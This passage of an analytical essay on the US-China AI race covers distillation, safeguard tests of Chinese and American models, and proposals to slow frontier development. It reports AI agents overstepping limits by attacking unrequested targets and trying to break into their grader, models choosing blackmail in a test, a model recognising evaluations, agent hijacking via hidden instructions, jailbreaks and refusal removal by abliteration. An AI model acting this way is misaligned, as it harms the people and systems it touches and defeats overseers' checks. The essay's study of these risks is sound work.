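Some work suggests that copying could make a follower less reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the follower is too weak to have much chance of winning, the follower waits, and the shared risk rises if it catches up. But a hostile follower that is fairly close may risk deploying an unsafe system because it sees no other way to win. In that case, the shared risk falls if it catches up. China's leading developers are only months behind, so the second case could apply to them if enmity is high enough.

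Some experimental evidence supports this too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game in which a safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The 338 players were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and less likely when they were ahead.

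The evidence on position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers had planned to test whether higher risk or a cautious temperament made people play safe. They found support for neither, and looked at position afterwards. Its effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and applied when both players had just played safe. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

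Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reached a different conclusion about parity. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly equal and do not consider a catastrophe bad enough, both race. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. By narrowing the gap, copying could lead both states to race where only one would have. If both consider losing control of AI bad enough, each prefers to pause, whatever the gap.

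*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the expected harm from a catastrophe as decisive, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it makes no difference. In the second paper, the catastrophe hurts both sides equally and cancels out of each side's calculation, so both race however terrible it would be. The papers seem to disagree because they differ on whether one side can reduce the total risk by holding back. A government that thinks its rival will build the same dangerous system anyway has little to gain from restraint.

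### Is there a race at all?

In all these models, both sides want to reach AGI first, but Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Their national programmes, such as "AI Plus", are meant to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government. China is also putting much of its effort into robots and other physical uses, where its factories give it an advantage. Chan says China is more focused on "several different AI races", for efficient models, wide adoption and physical uses, than on the race to AGI.

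The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls the AI arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. It argues that American policymakers turned a general concern about the misuse of AI into a policy of holding China back, which gave Beijing reason to fear an American monopoly. It also says that China's leading developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. Even if that is true, some of their customers may have military ties. Anthropic thought that one Kimi user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

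The essay notes that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk that the two countries would race by default. The two statements are compatible, because someone can think a race is dangerous and still expect it to happen.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, China's aims matter a great deal because the follower's enmity limits how much precaution the leader can take. If Beijing mainly wants better factories and hospitals, it might not see an American AGI as such a disaster. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader could maintain full safety even with the halved gap of 0.2. But the leader has to act on its own estimate of that enmity. If Washington wrongly estimates it at 0.8, American developers will cut their precautions to 0.25 to prevent a challenge that China would not have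 made.

Governments have made similar mistakes about a rival's capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that in 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and that the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

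Chinese policymakers' goals are also only part of the answer, because companies build the models. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence. Even if the Chinese government cares mostly about factories, it may still welcome a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI.

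## Whether safeguards are copied along with abilities

A Chinese model that is months behind the American frontier could still help a criminal write malware if it gained an American model's abilities through distillation but not its safeguards. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* gives this as a reason for sanctions, arguing that the original developer's guardrails "do not necessarily transfer" to a distilled model. Separately, once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, even if the developer copied no one.

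### What a student learns about refusing

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers to prompts the copier chose. A company that wants coding skill sends Claude coding problems, so it collects few refusals, and it discards most of those when it keeps only working solutions. The student is therefore trained on hardly any examples of Claude declining to write malware. How it responds to such a request depends mostly on its own developer's safety training.

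Distillation can also weaken that safety training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) started with student models that already refused harmful requests and trained them on a teacher model's answers to harmless tasks. The students became more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. The experiments trained only a small set of added weights, so the loss of safety might be larger or smaller when a developer retrains all of a model's weights. Safety declined slightly when the Shanghai researchers distilled o1's mathematical reasoning into Qwen.

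Adding refusals to the training examples does not reliably solve the problem. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained student models on o1-mini's safe answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini, an OpenAI model, only 3.1 per cent of the time, yet the students became less safe after training. The paper suggests that the students magnified small flaws in o1-mini.

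A developer with access to a model's internal workings has better options. As a model processes a request, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, *h*, known as its activations. Researchers can find a direction *v* in these numbers that corresponds to refusing, and shift the activations along it:

h′ = h + α · v

A positive α makes the model refuse more, and a negative α makes it refuse less. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher steered so strongly towards refusal that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students learned to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. A Chinese developer could use this technique on its own models, but not on Claude, because an API does not give customers access to the activations.

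### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Some traits can pass to a student through examples that seem to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Researchers give a teacher a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats.
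2. The teacher answers questions unrelated to cats.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student on these questions and answers.
4. They ask the student about animals, and it may now prefer cats.

A direction in the activations seems to carry the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers removed that direction from a teacher while it wrote the training data, and the student picked up almost none of the trait. They also steered a model with no special instructions along the same direction and filtered out any answers related to the trait. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired it. Checking the content of the examples may therefore not be enough to control what a student inherits, as *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns.

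In principle, the effect could pass on good traits as well as bad ones, so a Chinese model might absorb some of Claude's caution from its answers to programming questions. This is unlikely to happen much, because the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. It matters more to a company that distils a large model into smaller ones with the same origin, because the smaller models could inherit a hidden flaw in the large one from ordinary text. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the original discovery did not establish how the effect grows as a teacher's safeguards get weaker.

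### Tests of DeepSeek and GLM

In September 2025, NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compares Chinese and American safeguards. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 per cent.

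CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI placed it in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model and situation, the testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

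GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request was worded. It turned down most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

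American models are not secure either. In a competition reported by CAISI, attackers hijacked all 13 frontier models at least once. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (2026) tested several frontier models and found that, in the worst case, fewer than 6 per cent of answers were safe.

### Distillation or open release?

These comparisons are weak evidence about the effects of distillation, because CAISI did not test the same model with and without it. R1-0528 may have complied so readily because DeepSeek did little safety training. The American government also accuses GLM-5.2's developer of distillation, yet the model was harder to hijack than its Chinese rivals.

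The method of release explains part of the difference. In the safeguard tests of July 2026, CAISI ran American models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters in place. It ran Chinese models from downloaded weights without additional filters, because someone hosting their own copy would normally use them that way. This is a fair comparison of what a criminal could obtain, but not of how well each developer trained its model to refuse. A better test of training would compare Chinese and American open-weight models. The 2025 evaluation included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, but NIST's summary gives no separate safety figures for it.

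Tests of Kimi K3 show how much results can depend on the way a model is run. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) ran the model on Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter and the model's reasoning switched on, and then from the published weights on another company's servers, with both off. The audit included a fictional situation in which a model could resort to blackmail, and a test of whether models stay truthful when they have a reason to lie.

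| Model | Chose blackmail | Honesty score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's service | 4% | 0.94 |
| Kimi K3, other host | 22–26% | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 0.43 |

The audit was one person's work, and two settings changed at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the filter from that of reasoning. But it shows that the same weights can look safer than Claude on one measure in one setting, and about as unsafe as an old OpenAI model in another. The ranking changed again on a standard set of jailbreaks, which Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

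Moonshot's filter was strict, blocking 93 per cent of a set of biology questions that Agarwal classed as benign. Anthropic's filter blocked 757 of 1,273 questions on the same subject. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the model's trained refusals but not Moonshot's filter. In Agarwal's test, those refusals stopped 86.5 per cent of unsafe requests and only 4 per cent of harmless ones. They did not stop Kimi K3 from developing attacks on software when UK AISI / CAISI asked it to.

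Users can also easily remove trained refusals from an open-weight model by editing its weights to suppress the refusal direction, a technique known as abliteration. CAISI therefore treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. The same would be true of an American open-weight model or a Chinese one built without distillation. Distillation may make a model more capable before its release, but the developer loses control of the safeguards when it publishes the weights.

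### GLM-5.3 and staged release

Z.ai decided to hold back its next model because it was dangerous, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for vetted security partners. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects.

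Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons. But once Z.ai released the weights, people running their own copies could leave out the screening and monitoring.

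The trained refusals were weak too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Claude again had the advantage of running on its developer's servers. The security company Irregular, which tested GLM-5.3 independently, reported that the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

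GLM-5.3 came close to the original, Mythos Preview, in ability. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that it built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Blanco also cites Nathan Lambert's objection that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is some evidence against the most dire warnings, but attackers rarely disclose their tools, and defenders can use GLM-5.3 too.

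### Rules and safety work in China

Chinese law requires safeguards, though mainly against different harms. Since August 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and keep prohibited political content out of their models' answers. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. A mandatory national standard has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

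The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in China, not to copies that people run abroad. Similarly, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but only lightly in English, Spanish and Arabic. Chinese developers clearly know how to train a model to refuse, but their regulators have given them a stronger reason to make it refuse political requests than English requests for help with hacking.

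Chinese researchers also study the dangers that concern American laboratories. In July 2025 Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Like the American companies' policies, it sets thresholds at which a developer should take further precautions. The Shanghai laboratory also published test results for Chinese and American models. Companies are not required to adopt the framework.

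Anthropic gives a bleaker picture in *2028*, which says that as of 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The passage does not list the 13 or explain what counted as an evaluation, so readers cannot reproduce the figure. At least 15 Chinese companies maintain model families, so the choice of 13 could affect the result.

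The count also includes only published results, so a company that tested its models thoroughly but kept the results private would look the same as one that did no testing. Still, the count is consistent with CAISI's observation in July 2026 that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards or resistance to hijacking. The delay of GLM-5.3 the following month suggests that at least one company was changing its practice.

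### What spreads cheaply

Published techniques spread easily. A developer in Beijing can read how to train a model on human preferences or how to apply the method in *SafeSteer*, and then needs only its own model and some compute. Release practices can also spread by example, as Z.ai's two-week delay shows.

Tests also spread easily. Both CAISI, which has government resources, and Agarwal, who worked alone, used Inspect, free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. NIST is also seeking public comments on draft practices for measuring how much an AI system helps someone carry out a task, and any developer can read them.

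However, a safety test can lose its value once it is public, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Kimi K3 recognised that it was being tested in all 100 of the transcripts that Agarwal checked by hand. It quoted the name of the test in 42 of them and mentioned Anthropic, whose researchers devised the original scenario, in 53. Evaluators therefore have to keep some tests private, as CAISI does with its hijacking scenarios, and each new private test costs money.

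Monitoring is much harder to copy because it depends on controlling the servers. During the audit, OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access for "prohibitive biological use" after biology test questions passed through the account. OpenAI had flagged a safety tester rather than a real threat, but it could act only because the requests went through its own systems. Moonshot can monitor its own service this way, but not a copy of Kimi K3 running on someone else's machines.

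Monitoring also takes staff to investigate suspicious accounts and correct mistakes like this one, and every provider has to pay for its own. Any company can read RAND's security levels for protection against spies for free, but meeting them is also expensive. A Chinese developer that copied every published American safety method would still have to build these defences itself, and they would give it no control over models whose weights it had already published.

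## What a short lead means for safety work

A developer with a lead can stop to test and repair a model before a rival overtakes it. In Amodei's early example, a country two years ahead could spend six months making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. American developers led by about five to seven months in mid-2026, so six months of safety work would use up most or all of their lead.

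People have drawn four conclusions from this. Some want to lengthen the lead first, so that there is more time for safety work later. Others want to slow down now, because a follower that depends on copying would have to slow down too. A third group would put money into safety methods that rivals will adopt. The last group opposes any slowdown because they fear China would overtake the United States.

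### Making the lead longer

Anthropic's *2028* makes the fullest case for protecting the lead first. It describes two versions of that year. In one, the US government has closed the loopholes that let Chinese developers get American chips and has curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has done neither. Chinese models are a few months behind, and Huawei and Alibaba use data centres with older chips to sell cheaper models across much of the developing world.

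Anthropic expects a long lead to last because an advantage in compute grows over time. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods, and the resulting models help build the next ones. The company cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector.

Anthropic argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to set rules for AI, and that Beijing would be more willing to discuss safety with a rival far ahead of it. But it does not say how much of that time developers should spend on safety. In its favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that American developers have not slowed down much to work on safety.

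A long lead could also provoke the trailing side. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and why a slightly better model should outweigh factories, energy and alliances. In the formal race model, doubling the lead does not improve safety if it also doubles the enmity.

### The call to slow down

In July 2026 an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" drew attention to the second option, slowing AI progress so that alignment research can catch up. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. *America First* discusses the letter and does not endorse an immediate global slowdown, but it argues that there is a strong case for building the tools for one before anybody needs them.

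In September, chief executives took up the idea, which had previously appeared in open letters. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the growth of capabilities without halting training.

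Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, and tried to break into the software that graded their work. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

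In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because models were too weak to show the faults that now worry researchers. Current models deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study these faults. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if developers used it for alignment.

The essay proposes three steps, which could overlap:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and its training methods as well as its finished models.
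2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed the plan within hours, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

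### What Anthropic has committed to

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the proposal into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced what Anthropic would do in the meantime. Amodei still rejects stopping altogether as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic's voluntary measures are experiments that it has not promised to continue.

| Subject | Proposed law | Anthropic's own step |
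|---|---|---|
| Using a new frontier model to improve the next one | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | A wait of 14 days |
| Training the next model | No training above set levels of capability unless safety and security have kept up | Pre-training put back from November to January at the earliest |
| Release | Government or licensed testers could block it | No general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve |
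| Outside scrutiny | Evaluators with employee-like access | Such evaluators have started work |
| Assessing risks | At the start of training or internal use, with disclosure of serious incidents | – |

The waiting period is meant to limit recursive self-improvement. If each model helps design the next, generations arrive faster and faster, and a fixed wait sets a minimum time between them. Anthropic will let safety and security staff use the new model during the 14-day wait, which gives their work a small head start over capability research.

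Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this absurdly little. If six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, and no capability research happens during the waits, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. On the same assumptions, the proposed legal wait would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Both figures are generous, because a company could continue capability research with its older models during the waits.

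Häggström's main objection is that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors must do the same. On this view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have defended it in replies to him.

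Amodei, by contrast, claims in the essay that "a six-week delay is very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). His reason, according to Parekh, is that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. Six weeks is a fifth to a quarter of a lead of five to seven months over China, but it could be most of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, its nearest rival and also an American company.

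### Who decides the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and concludes that a company in the competition should not design the rules. Amodei wants the government to require testing that Anthropic already does, which would give Anthropic an advantage. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale, which went ahead on 19 November.

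Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks obey those supervisors because a government backs them. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic would have no such power. If Anthropic's funders paid evaluators as much as the company's own staff earn, the evaluators would depend on the company, and if they were paid a fifth as much, they would sooner or later apply for jobs there. Karpf expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose its fraud.

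The November outline partly answers this objection. It would let government or licensed testers block training as well as release, and companies that complied with the law could still be sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the provision on lawsuits and agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws. But until Congress acts, Anthropic sets its own limits and can lift them.

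Investors did not seem to mind the limits. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. Investors may have thought that caution would be good for the company, or that a six-week delay would not affect its profits.

### If America slowed and China did not

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the important question is what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. The answer depends on homegrown capability, meaning what Chinese developers could achieve without American models, smuggled chips or secrets. The size of the current gap therefore does not settle whether the United States can risk slowing down.

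AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. In a variant called "Domestic-first Plan A", the United States starts without China. It would regulate its own companies strictly enough to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to an acceptable level, which would require a long slowdown. If other countries did not regulate too, it would seek an agreement later.

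Some invented numbers show what such a plan depends on. Suppose that America leads by 6 units of capability and has been gaining 1 unit a month. It slows to 0.5. If the rival's homegrown pace is *h* units a month, it draws level after

t = 6 / (h − 0.5) months

as long as *h* is more than 0.5. If *h* is 0.5 or less, it never does. The extra time that America gains is half of *t*, because at half speed it takes twice as long to cover the same ground.

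| Rival's homegrown pace (invented) | Months until it draws level | Extra months America gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Never | No limit |
| 0.6 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 6 |

A six-month lead gives America more than six months for safety work if the rival is slower than America's old pace. It gives exactly six months only in the last row, where the rival needs no help to match that pace. America also gains more time by slowing down than by stopping. If it stopped completely, a rival with a pace of 0.6 would catch up in 10 months, compared with 30 if America slowed down.

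The formula leaves out copying during the slowdown. Copying could bring a rival with a homegrown pace of 0.3 closer to America, but it could not keep that rival in front.

### Which row is China in?

The historical record points towards the bottom of the table. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, so they have improved about as fast. Some of that speed came from copying. But if distillation reduces the compute needed by a fixed proportion, as in the estimate that losing it would set China back two to six months, then losing it would delay Chinese developers once without changing their later pace. Their homegrown pace would be close to 1. Without copying they would be seven to 13 months behind, so if America moved at half speed, it would stay ahead for 14 to 26 months and gain seven to 13 months for safety.

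Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. A Chinese developer's pace would then be 1 divided by 1.9, or 0.53, which is near the middle of the table. If America's pace were 0.5 and the gap were 6 units, the Chinese developer would need about 19 years to catch up.

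The two estimates differ so much because they describe different ways of doing research. For most of the period since 2023, people did the research, and chips were only one of the things they needed. Parrack's estimate is for a time when AI systems do much of the research and a company with more chips can run more of them. Amodei's first reason for pacing is that this change has already begun. If so, the same change that makes a slowdown more urgent also gives the United States more room for one, provided that China does not obtain far more chips.

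Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. An American company could therefore match its Chinese rival's research speed with 29 per cent of its own compute. With 57 per cent, twice what the rival has, it would still do research 1.4 times as fast. It could use the rest of its compute for safety, security and customers. Parrack calls this pacing, which means capping the compute used for research while continuing to sell models.

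However, the calculation compares individual companies. Parrack puts the national advantage in chips at nine to one (Epoch AI's shares imply about seven to one), but American companies compete with one another for those chips. If China pooled its developers' compute and the United States did not, each American company would face a much larger rival. Parrack raises this objection and the possibility that export controls fail during a slowdown.

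Theft could also erase the lead all at once. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can steal weights or research secrets, and wants American companies to use the time they gain to secure them. Even someone who cares only about staying ahead therefore has a reason to slow down.

*America First* suggests a less demanding version, in which American companies delay releasing new abilities but continue to develop them internally. Chinese developers would have less to copy, and American companies would keep their lead. But the delay would not address Amodei's main fears. OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's own tests, and a model can help build its successor before it is released.

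### The case against slowing

Parekh reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's September plan and that Washington called it a hoax. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had spent the week posting about the importance of winning. But by November, according to Amodei, the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended steps for the whole industry similar to the plan's embedded evaluators.

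TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China also objected to the plan, calling it a "Cold War tactic". That reaction is easy to understand, since Amodei insisted on keeping export controls during the slowdown. China would be asked to slow down by a rival that was still restricting its access to chips.

Opponents of a slowdown are right that it carries a risk. If China's homegrown pace is close to 1, a slowdown that lasts too long gives China the lead. Mowshowitz answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Even Bauschard, who doubts that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei claims, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues.

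Going at full speed has drawbacks too. Parrack counts failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release at OpenAI, which together delayed the company by weeks to months. That is at least as long as Anthropic's planned six-week delay, and OpenAI could not choose when it lost the time. OpenAI also had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved on their systems. But this is one company's experience, and a competitor might take the same risks and be luckier.

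A government might abandon a slowdown while America was still ahead if it treated a public ranking as proof that China had taken the lead. *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* argues that a Chinese developer could come first on a major public ranking, and that this would change how the world sees the contest. The prediction is plausible, since Kimi K3 topped Arena's ranking for building web pages while it was still about five months behind on the broader Epoch index.

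### Paying for safety that others will use

A company that pays to develop a new AI capability has it to itself only until rivals catch up. If it publishes a safety method, rivals' use of that method is part of the benefit, because an accident in Hangzhou could harm Americans too. Fast copying therefore makes safety research look like a better investment for a country. The investment is less attractive for a single company, which pays the whole cost while competitors share the gain, but governments and charities don't have that problem.

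Amodei thinks companies can gain from safety anyway, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This works best between employers who compete for the same people. It would put less pressure on DeepSeek or Moonshot, since most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay in America. Chinese developers can still read whatever Anthropic publishes.

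Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which also encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence. If even the best current safety practices are "woefully inadequate", as he believes, the influence does not justify encouraging that race.

Few figures are available on what AI developers spend on safety, and even fewer for Chinese developers. The most concrete recent ones are for staff. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are now following, including several of its most senior capability leaders. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. At that salary, 100 people cost $40 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Senior staff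 earn far more, and Anthropic may lose more from the capability research that the transferred staff no longer do than it spends on their salaries.

Some of Anthropic's new effort will also go into securing its own systems. Its staff have found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems there, using the company's models for much of the search, and Anthropic now keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. These measures protect the lead but don't make Chinese models safer, whereas an alignment technique could if Anthropic published it.

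### Whether competition has changed safety decisions

There is direct evidence that competition makes companies less careful than they think they should be. Amodei considers a wait of 60 to 90 days a promising rule for everyone, yet Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. It had earlier made some of its safety commitments conditional on other companies matching them. The resignation of Coxon, who had worked at two of the competitors, is further evidence, though a departing employee sees only part of how a company makes decisions.

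But competition did not stop developers from delaying or cancelling some releases as a precaution. Anthropic delayed its next model and paused general releases with OpenAI close behind. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the CEO's call for guardrails. OpenAI had cancelled a release in September. In China, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, although it was competing with dozens of other developers.

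Kimi K3 halved the American lead on the Epoch index in July, and American companies became more cautious over the following months. This timing does not fit the simplest version of premise 4, that a shorter lead makes developers less careful. However, the summer's accidents probably had more to do with the companies' caution than anything Moonshot did. Without those accidents, a closer Chinese rival might have made the companies less careful.

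## Measures to prevent copying

A slowdown by American companies would gain more time if Chinese developers could not keep up by copying. Ending distillation completely would probably set them back two to six months, so measures against it can achieve no more than that. Limits on chips could achieve more, because developers need chips whether or not they copy.

### Finding the accounts

The most direct defence is to look for customers whose requests suggest they are building a training set. According to Just Security, Anthropic uses programs that classify traffic by its pattern, along with behavioural fingerprinting, which can identify an operator by its habits. Anthropic then closes the accounts, but resellers replace them within hours.

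Systems that detect distillation can also flag honest customers. Suppose 1 per cent of a million accounts are distilling a model, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 9,500 copiers and 9,900 honest customers. Looking for groups of accounts that share payment details or send near-identical prompts reduces false flags, because an honest customer is unlikely to match on several clues.

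Wildeford and Bearman recommend slowing down accounts that behave like copiers. But a cap on each account's requests would do little to stop them. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days to Alibaba, through almost 25,000 accounts. That is an average of about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. Even if each account lasted a week before Anthropic closed it, the average would be about 165 a day, which a programmer using a coding agent heavily could easily reach.

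Wildeford and Bearman also want providers to verify the identity of heavy users, as banks do. This would make each new account more expensive, but only a large increase would matter. If a usable false identity cost a reseller $50, 25,000 of them would cost $1.25 million, or about four cents per exchange. Honest customers would have to hand over documents, and some people with good reasons for privacy would lose access.

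None of this stops a reseller from selling conversations that ordinary programmers had with Claude. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers direct distillation campaigns simple enough to stop but this trade much harder to catch. Wildeford and Bearman suggest suing the resellers, whose business depends on low legal risk. Some of them may be within reach of American courts.

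### Hiding or spoiling the answers

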